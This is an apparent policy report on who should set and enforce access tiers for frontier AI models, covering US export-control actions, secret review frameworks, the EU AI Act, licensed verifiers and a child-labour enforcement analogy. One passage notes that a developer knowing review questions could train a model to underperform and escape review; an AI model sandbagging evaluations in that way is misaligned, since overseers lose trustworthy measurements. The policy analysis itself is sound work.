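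OpenAI's test results didn't obviously justify such a narrow launch. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level on its scale. The company also limited Terra to the preview, although it described the model's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public already had. The government may have based its request on other evidence.

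On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The phrase suggests that OpenAI was waiting for permission, even if no law required it.

### Who approves the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. According to Enterprise DNA's account of the same report, the White House also said that the companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

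According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's source described a central body called Gold Eagle with authority to decide which partners would get new models. The executive order gives the government a much weaker role. It lets developers "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners, and the clearinghouse it creates is for finding software flaws and distributing repairs.

CNBC's report still relies on unnamed sources. It became more plausible in October, when Anthropic confirmed that it and the government jointly review applicants for the highest tier of its programme. That confirmation covers only one tier at one company and does not show that the government controls every partner list.

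### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed that the administration had finished its framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to discuss the framework, which the White House had no plans to publish, Fortune (2026) reported.

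Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people and other press reports, collected by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but officials hadn't clearly defined either condition.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models.
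- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, for up to 30 days.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access.

The limit on employees is surprising because it would restrict the developer's own use of a model before release, which public access tiers don't affect. Leaving out open-weight models is easier to understand for trusted partner access, since nobody can reserve a model for partners once anyone can download it. But the government could still test such a model before publication, when a warning would be most useful.

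In early August about 100 organisations had access, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). By September many companies wanted to become trusted partners, but people outside the administration didn't understand the process, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

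More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House that month to ask it to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms were present when officials went through the framework.

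The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release.

### The accord and its December dates

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on 29 September to a four-point safety plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The plan relies on self-regulation.

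Most recently, officials met the companies on 3 December to settle dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

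The terms reported so far don't cover who may use a model. The accord could still affect access indirectly, for example if an auditor found a company's controls too weak for a planned release. But it includes no criteria for a rejected applicant to meet and doesn't specify how the government chooses trusted partners.

### The dispute over secrecy

De Mooy grants that the government may need to review powerful models before release and to keep some technical details classified. She objects that a developer can't know in advance whether the rules will cover its model, how long a review will last or how to challenge the result.

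Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on those tasks and escape review. Publishing a threshold might also reveal to rival governments which capabilities the NSA considers most dangerous. De Mooy replies that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret.

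That precedent helps her argument, but the comparison isn't exact. An encryption key's length is a fixed property of a product, whereas a model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools and prompts testers provide. A published number would mean little without the test. The government could instead publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, which would give developers some warning without helping adversaries much.

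The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the criteria for choosing partners. Publishing partners' names could help attackers decide whose accounts to steal. But it is hard to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing that a partner must, for example, run critical infrastructure and have secure logins. Anthropic publishes conditions of this kind for its own programme.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access to a model and refusing the other's. It doesn't claim that this has happened, but worries that outsiders would have no good way to find out without published criteria or decisions.

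De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, allow appeals to another authority and let a release go ahead by default when the review period ends. The executive order includes none of these, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over a formal directive. An informal request like the one OpenAI received is harder to challenge, because officially the company made the decision itself.

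Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that, if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a short suspension, since advance notice would have given attackers time to use the bypass before the models went off. But it doesn't justify withholding an explanation after the models were off, when the matter was no longer urgent. An expiry date, like those on temporary drug listings, would have put pressure on officials to explain.

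Large firms gain from the present arrangement because they have seen rules that smaller competitors haven't, and because early access lets trusted partners improve their products and defences before anyone else. The effect on open-weight developers is less clear. They avoid the review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. American firms as a group could also lose. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable interruptions push users towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable.

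Another objection concerns free expression. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, by Combs, quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who warned of a few people controlling "an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. The June directive shows why this concern is serious. Officials were worried about help with hacking, but their order also took Fable away from people using it to write essays or study history. A restriction on security work alone would have interfered much less with speech.

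Critics from different political camps don't accept that the scheme is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress uses almost the same words and argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Anthropic had worked with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order, and US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The directive therefore doesn't look like punishment for refusing to cooperate. But it showed other developers that the government could shut off a model within hours, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later. A company may be legally free to decline such a request, but it now has to consider whether an export-control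 letter might follow.

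## Which bodies should set the tiers

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could shut off an AI model within hours, and developers admit or reject users every day. Having this power doesn't settle who ought to use it. Setting and running access tiers involves four jobs:

1. measuring what a model can do;
2. fixing how much risk is acceptable;
3. listing hazardous uses;
4. admitting or rejecting applicants.

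The first three jobs belong to a designating body and the last to a gatekeeper. One organisation could do all four, but the jobs require different abilities. As in drug scheduling, the people who measure a danger have no special insight into how much of that danger the public should accept.

Five standards are useful for judging any candidate:

- Knowledge: does it understand the model, the field of use and the likely attackers?
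- Independence: can it decide without gaining or losing money or power from the result?
- Legitimacy: do the people who bear the consequences have good reason to accept its decisions, even ones they dislike?
- Speed: can it act before a decision is out of date?
- Openness to appeal: can someone who loses get reasons, and a second decision from somebody else?

These standards conflict. The people who know a new model best usually work for the company selling it, and hearing appeals takes time. The importance of each standard also varies by job. A hospital under attack needs an answer to its application within hours, but a country can spend months deciding how much risk it will accept.

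### Developers

The case for leaving all four jobs to developers has three premises:

1. A developer knows its model before anyone else does, and sees how people try to misuse it.
2. It can act at once, because it hosts the model and can change the safeguards or cut off a user.
3. A private company may generally choose its customers.

The first two premises are true and give good reason to involve developers in measuring capability and applying the rules. They don't show that a developer should decide how much risk is acceptable, since most of the people a cyberattack would harm are not the developer's customers.

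The third premise gets weaker as access becomes more valuable. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's choices can shift business between rival security firms. Anthropic also sells a code scanner, so some applicants may be its competitors.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly if doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many developers' fears about safety are genuine but that commercial motives matter too. He points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper rivals threaten OpenAI and Anthropic. A strict rule that only large companies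 can meet would help both.

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute think tank, published a detailed version of the case against developers deciding alone. It describes three risks:

- Gaps in protection. No company knows all the software that telephone networks, power grids and banks depend on, so it may overlook a whole sector.
- Distorted markets. A rejected firm can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or lack of connections, and its competitors gain an advantage.
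- Poor coordination. A model can reveal flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

Competition between AI companies protects legitimate applicants a little, because a firm rejected by Anthropic can try OpenAI and a developer loses money by turning away good customers. But a malicious applicant can also try the second company, and competition for customers puts pressure on both to be lenient.

### A civilian regulator

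A public regulator can act for people who aren't a developer's customers, and it can compel the developer to hand over information. Courts and voters can check how it uses its powers. Developers have sometimes supported this approach, as when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Other early proposals went further. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that some would have allowed only certified national centres to train or run such models.

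The EU has the most developed working example. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The procedure, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, works like this:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
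2. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands.
3. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.
4. The developer of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.
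5. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A developer that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer can work out before training starts whether its model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so it has to notify the Commission early. If a rival trains an equally capable model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption doesn't apply, and someone has to identify the model another way.

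The scientific panel is meant to help with that. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, and they may not have conflicts of interest with AI developers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A simple majority of members can approve an alert. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the Commission may refuse.

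An alert lets the Commission investigate a model and then decide whether to designate it, using criteria that include the model's size, training data and number of registered users. This separates measurement from policy fairly well, although the number of users measures how far harm could spread rather than what the model can do.

Toh and Jain call statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. The EU's experience partly supports this. The Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel 22 months after the Act entered into force, and the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began,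 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law.

Designation requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Its larger limitation is that it doesn't determine who may use the model, so a hospital in Lyon that wants Mythos still has to apply to Anthropic.

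### Security agencies

Supporters of having security agencies set the tiers argue that the gravest misuse would come from foreign states and organised criminals. Intelligence agencies know more than anyone else about what these groups can already do. Much of that knowledge is secret, so testers without security clearances can't use it.

US Representative Josh Gottheimer makes this argument for the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, for a review of up to 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government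 missed its deadline.

That deadline is a real improvement on the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which has no default outcome. The bill also deals with one of the complaints in Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. Their organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the order in June but objected to its undisclosed threshold and its focus on cyber capability. IAPS also raised three other problems:

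- The order gives outside evaluators no apparent role, and government testers may not keep up with the number of new models.
- It should explicitly cover models that developers use internally and never release.
- Thirty days may be too short, since outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

The last point conflicts with the interests of defenders, who want good tools quickly. A longer review produces better measurements but delays their access to the model.

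In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel makes a more basic objection. The commentary applies the idea of "securitisation", in which officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a few people may decide it outside ordinary politics. Hurel accepts that powerful models matter to national security, but expects three problems if security officials control access. Each company and government will invent its own rules, other countries will be excluded, and the government will find it easier to shape what companies offer because each company has to negotiate alone.

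Hurel contrasts the US scheme with the EU's, under which officials can also demand access to a model but must rely on published legal powers. She wants any government review to follow established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need for as long as they need it. It isn't clear, for example, whether officials chose 30 days because a cyber review takes that long or because the companies would agree to it.

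The NSA's independence is also a problem, because it spies on foreign networks and so has its own reasons to want a model that finds software flaws, and to get it before everyone else. Supporters of rapid AI development have another objection. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the administration's strategy for staying ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

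Some threats are secret, and a public body that doesn't know about them will set bad limits. This is a reason to let agencies measure capability and advise on it, but not to let them decide which hospital gets a model.

### Private verifiers and standards bodies

Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies. They want national AI safety institutes to certify tiers, and an international standards body to publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. They model the standards body on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules that let computers communicate.

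The comparison with internet standards bodies is encouraging but imperfect. A company that ignores an internet protocol ends up with products that can't connect to anyone else's, whereas a developer that ignores an access standard may gain customers. A standards body for access would therefore need a government or large buyers to enforce its rules.

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would instead license private firms to check developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization". The verifier would continually assess whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. If it found an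 imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The letter that shut down Fable 5 in June came with none of these protections.

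Supporters of private verifiers argue that nobody yet knows how to test these models well, and that the methods change faster than Congress can legislate. They expect competing firms to improve the tests faster than one government office would. They say the government can keep control by setting the overall standard and revoking bad verifiers' licences. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this approach, makes most of these points, and King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that funding the government's own testing centre wouldn't be enough, because the necessary tests don't exist.

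Verifiers have a reason to be lenient, since the developer hires them. Crane operators' examiners also compete for customers, but they lose very little income by failing one applicant, whereas a verifier might depend on a single AI company for much of its income. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

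Revocation works best when mistakes come to light quickly, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal them reliably. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is about 98% (0.999^20). Officials would have to catch the leniency by repeating tests and studying near misses, which takes expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

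The bill also mixes two of the four jobs. It defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions are acceptable, because one puts a higher value on faster drug discovery, and the developer could then hire that one. In practice, private firms would decide how much risk the public should bear, although Fathom praises the bill for setting a single public standard.

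Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, more of those models would fall outside the law each year. Patrick Hedger of the industry trade group NetChoice, by contrast, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that mandatory audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.

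Congress hasn't passed the bill. In November Trahan released a revised outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fathom reports that Connecticut has passed a law creating a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers. A company that passes verification gets some help defending itself against private lawsuits. The state university will evaluate the results, which should provide some of the first real evidence about whether verifiers stay independent.

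OpenAI's recent agreements show why it is hard to find assessors with both knowledge and independence. In November it chose four outside groups, including METR, to assess its safety work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Outsiders normally get much less. But OpenAI picked the assessors, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

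### A body with seats for everyone affected

A body representing developers, users, workers and the public could instead set the tiers. International labour law already requires governments to consult employers and workers about hazardous jobs. The case for doing something similar with AI is that each group knows something the others don't. A nurse, for instance, knows what happens on a ward when the network fails, which a developer may not. People are also more likely to accept a rule if someone represented them when it was made.

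The EU's closest equivalent is the Advisory Forum, which draws members from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. The Commission set it up alongside the scientific panel (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026), and both can only advise. Keeping the two bodies separate is sensible because it gives lobbyists no vote on whether a model meets a technical test.

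Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would require AI companies to have a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These directors would see internal information that an outside council might never get, but a few seats may not change a board's decisions. Companies worth at least $1 billion would also need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new authority, and all would need reapproval every ten years. A vote of Congress on each large company would be slow and easy to politicise.

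Aspen Digital's proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, is more modest. It would have developers, government and affected industries agree on public answers to five questions:

- Who is eligible? Mainly organisations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings.
- What must participants do? Handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share what they learn.
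- In what order do they get access? In phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads.
- Who coordinates? Existing bodies, such as the councils through which US infrastructure companies work with the government.
- Who defines the rules on use, misuse and penalties? Aspen Digital wants these to be explicit and consistently enforced, but leaves open who would have the final say.

The proposal does not require a licensing law. It copies coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. That practice brought order to a chaotic field. But a flaw becomes mostly harmless once everyone has installed the repair, while a model can keep finding new ones. The people who wrote disclosure rules also never had to decide which companies could own a powerful tool.

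Everyone who wrote the proposal works for Comcast, a large US telecoms company that would probably qualify for early access. This doesn't make them wrong about secrecy, but it illustrates the main danger of a mixed body, which is that the seats for "users" are likely to go to firms that can afford policy staff. A hospital would struggle to send anyone, and an independent researcher has no association to nominate them. Reserving and paying for seats for such users would help, but the body's members would still need technical advice that doesn't come from the developers.

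### An international body

Kembery and colleagues argue that a bad decision about access in one country creates risks in every other, because people can copy published weights across borders. National rules may also undercut each other if developers move to wherever the rules are weakest. An international body could set common minimum rules and give countries without a leading AI company a say in them.

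Sargent and colleagues describe earlier proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The AI agency would keep a register of approved operators, inspect the sites where developers train models and require technical reports while the models run. Governments that treat AI as a military advantage are unlikely to allow this soon. Even Kembery and colleagues, who favour international consensus, expect talks on verifiable agreements to take three years or more.

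Hurel would address the problem of speed by starting small. Governments and companies could quickly agree on names for the levels of access, and publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, leaving formal standards for later. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers one piece of this, a common scale for how much of a model an outside evaluator can see. The scale runs from only sending requests to inspecting the model's internals. It would let a British tester and an American company know that they were discussing the same level of access, though it wouldn't settle who gets that access.

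### Whom the public would trust

Surveys suggest that Americans want oversight but disagree on who should provide it. Sargent and colleagues used the RAND Corporation's national survey panel. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute, which focuses on AI risk, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

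| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems? | "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among the other choices, multinational and public-private partnerships led |
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults, 25 February 2026 | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees? | 67% agreed |
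| AI Policy Institute | US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 14% for mandatory standards |

These results are compatible, because people can want both binding standards and companies that refuse some uses. The ITIF poll took place during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Someone who thinks a company may refuse the military doesn't necessarily think it should choose between two rival security firms.

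The survey closest to our question is by Sargent and colleagues, but they asked people who should run AI systems, not who should set tiers. They treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they distrust everyone on the list. In their statistical model, for each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI on a ten-point scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, while the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%.

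Trust in government also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. A body whose leaders change with each president may therefore lose the confidence of half the public every few years. This is a reasonable argument for giving its leaders fixed terms and requiring it to publish the reasons for its decisions.

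### Who gets left out

Small organisations lose out under almost every arrangement, and even those that get access may not benefit much. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS points out that hospitals often have tight budgets and very small security teams, so a powerful model alone won't make them safer. They also need tools that fit their existing work, realistic testing and people to help install the tools. Whoever sets the tiers should therefore count how many hospitals have repaired their systems, as well as how many have been approved for access.

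Aspen Digital's criteria give priority to organisations, so independent researchers might not qualify. Access is also uncertain for researchers who study the models themselves. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it, Hurel notes, and developers hesitate to share much with the AI Office because it also regulates them.

Whole countries can be left out too. When Fable 5 was switched off in June, allied governments saw that their hospitals and companies could lose a leading model overnight because of a decision in Washington. Hurel expects some countries to try to build their own models and others to rely on open-weight models. Both reactions have begun. A group of British defence and technology firms plans to build its own models, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the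 Chinese company Alibaba.

Kembery and colleagues note that limits on retraining a model could hurt speakers of languages the model handles badly, because they most need to adapt it.

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 64% said that poorer countries would benefit meaningfully from AI only if developers built it very differently, with less data, energy and computing power. Nearly 70% expected leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035.

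Excluding other countries also weakens the tiers, because a country that has moved to open-weight models no longer depends on Anthropic's approval and is less affected by its rules. An American body that wants its tiers to work abroad therefore has a selfish reason to give foreign hospitals a fair way to get access.

### Dividing the four jobs

None of the candidates should do everything, but most of them are good at something. One reasonable division would be:

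| Job | Who does it | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | The developer tests first, then a licensed outside tester. Security agencies test for secret threats | A second licensed tester |
| Fixing acceptable risk | A civilian regulator, under a published law and after public comment | The courts |
| Listing hazardous uses | The same regulator, advised by a council of developers, users, workers and the public | The regulator must answer petitions, and emergency entries expire |
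| Admitting applicants | The developer, under published criteria, with a government check for the highest tier only | A reviewer outside the company |

The regulator should assign the outside tester and collect the fee from the developer, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Developers keep the fourth job because they can process thousands of applications quickly and already monitor their users. The outside reviewer mainly serves rejected applicants who suspect that the developer is protecting its own products or favouring one of their rivals. An international body could begin by getting countries to accept one another's test results.

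Suppose testers and officials disagree about a new model (the numbers here are invented). The testers ask 200 beginners to break into a practice network. Half use the model, and the other half use tools anyone can download. With the model, 30 of 100 succeed, compared with 20 of 100 without it, so the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The regulator's published rule allows general release if a model adds less than 15 points.

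The model passes on the best estimate. But with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the true figure could easily be above 15. The regulator has to decide before the test whether the rule goes by the best estimate or the top of the range, which depends on how much risk is acceptable. If it chooses the top of the range, the model stays restricted until a larger trial gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 points, and the model would pass.

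Officials still don't want to release it, because many hospitals haven't repaired a serious flaw that came to light last month. They may well be right, but the testers' figure doesn't justify refusing, and they can't ask the testers to change it. They could lower the 15-point limit after public comment, which would take months. More sensibly, they could issue a temporary restriction that names the flaw, expires after 45 days and leaves vetted defenders with access. The developer could challenge it, and the regulator would then have to show that the hospitals were in danger. If most of these hospitals installed the repair within three weeks, the regulator would have to lift the restriction early.

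If the model added 20 points, officials might still want to release it, perhaps to keep up with a foreign competitor. They would then have to raise the limit publicly. Voters would know that the testers had found the model too dangerous under the old limit, and who had accepted the extra risk.

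## How graded permissions are enforced and evaded

To enforce an access tier, someone has to check users at entry, record what they do, detect and punish breaches, and hear appeals. US labour inspectors have done this work for decades under child labour law, and the figures they publish can help show how much enforcement a permission scheme needs.

### Age certificates and inspectors

US child labour law fines the employer, not the child. An employer can protect itself with an age certificate, an official document confirming that a worker is old enough. Under the rule in eCFR's *Certificates of Age*, an employer with an unexpired certificate on file hasn't broken the age limit, even if the worker turns out to be too young. This gives employers a good reason to check ages and inspectors a record to look at.

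Some states also require work permits for teenagers, but several have abolished them. Indiana went further in 2026 and ended its system for recording teenage employment, although the legislature's analysts acknowledged that this would impede enforcement. The Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026), from a think tank that favours stricter labour laws, cites research in which states that required permits had fewer violations. Those states may differ in other ways, but permits would plausibly help, because without them inspectors have to find out which workers are teenagers before checking what they do.

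The federal inspectors work for the Wage and Hour Division of the Department of Labor. They check for child labour in every investigation under the Fair Labor Standards Act, along with enforcing rules on minimum wages, overtime and family leave. They follow up complaints and also choose some workplaces to visit themselves. The Economic Policy Institute's *Number of federal wage and hour investigators is at a historic low* counts 611 investigators in May 2025, about half the 1978 peak of 1,232. According to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the laws they enforce cover more than 12 million workplaces. That is about 19,600 per investigator, which would take nearly 80 years to visit at a rate of one every working day.

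The division therefore depends on complaints and on choosing its targets well. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Review of WHD Efforts to Address Child Labor Law Violation Challenges* (2025) explains why complaints are scarce. Workers fear retaliation or trouble over their immigration status, and some speak Indigenous languages that the division's translation service doesn't cover. Investigators also said their software was outdated.

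| Fiscal year | Cases with violations | Children involved | Children in hazardous work | Fines | Fines per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858 | 3,073 | 544 | $3.2 million | $1,036 |
| 2023 | 955 | 5,792 | 502 | $8.0 million | $1,388 |
| 2024 | 736 | 4,030 | 365 | $15.2 million | $3,763 |
| 2025 | 976 | 5,272 | 773 | $37.2 million | about $7,060 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the US Department of Labor. The 2025 case numbers are from the Economic Policy Institute, and the 2025 fines are from Legis1, which relays a Congressional Research Service report. The last column is the fines divided by the number of children.

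These are violations that inspectors found, so a rise can mean more illegal work, better detection or both, and a fall could mean only that fewer people were looking for violations. The division attributed the jump in 2023 to a campaign against child labour begun that February, but the Inspector General did not confirm this.

### Fines and blocked shipments

The maximum fine is $16,035 for each child, or $72,876 for a violation that kills or seriously injures one. The department can double the higher amount if the violation was repeated or wilful, according to J. J. Keller. Both limits normally rise with inflation, but they stayed the same in 2026 because a lapse in government funding interrupted the collection of price data.

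Since November 2023 the Department of Labor has set fines per violation instead of per child. An employer who puts a 15-year-old on a meat slicer late on a school night has broken more than one rule and can now be fined for each. This probably explains much of the rise in fines per child. The department's lawyers told the Inspector General that the change was a powerful deterrent and that most employers settled without long litigation. But the lawyers are not neutral about their own policy, and the number of cases reached a new high two years later.

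Fines also arrive late. Bloomberg Government's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* reports that only 18% of the back wages and penalties in the 2025 figures came from violations found that year, and that the oldest cases dated back to 2008. One contractor was fined $1.9 million over about 200 children who had worked for it between 2008 and 2013, all of whom were adults by the time of the fine.

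The "hot goods" rule is a faster sanction, which lets the department ask a court to stop a company from shipping goods across state lines if they come from an establishment where illegal child labour took place. The company may have to pay its fines before the department lifts its objection. For a firm with a warehouse full of chicken, a week's delay could cost more than the fine. Courts have also made some employers give up their profits from illegal child labour, and the money can go to the children.

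An employer that disputes a fine has 15 days to object and can then get a hearing before an administrative law judge, whereas users punished by an AI company mostly appeal to that same company.

### The Packers Sanitation case

Packers Sanitation Services, which cleaned meat plants at night, paid $1.5 million in February 2023 after investigators found that it had employed at least 102 children, aged 13 to 17, at 13 plants in eight states. The children handled hazardous chemicals and cleaned saws and head splitters. *Packers Sanitation (PSSI) Pays $1.5 Million for Employing 102 Children* (Food Processing, 2023) reports a fine of $15,138 for each child, the maximum at the time.

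The total fine came to about $91 for each of the company's 17,000 employees. The department investigated 55 of the about 450 meat plants where the company had contracts, according to Shepherd (2023), in *Sanitation Company Fined for Child Labor Violations at Meat-Packing Plants*. The number of children who worked at the remaining plants, roughly 395, is unknown.

Federal officials said the company's own systems had flagged some of the workers as minors and that the company ignored the flags. A check at entry does little if nobody acts on the result, so a protection like the age certificate should cover only honest mistakes.

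### When breaking the rule pays

Economists often treat a penalty as a price that an offender might or might not have to pay. If p is the probability of detection, F the fine and G the gain from the breach, then a company that cares only about money obeys when

pF > G

Suppose a cleaning company saves $2,000 by employing one child for a year (an invented figure). For p, we can use the share of Packers Sanitation's plants that the department investigated, 55/450, or about 12%. The expected penalty is then

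0.12 × $15,138 ≈ $1,850

This is less than the $2,000 gain, so the company would do slightly better by breaking the law. The fine alone would deter it only if it expected to be caught more than 13% of the time.

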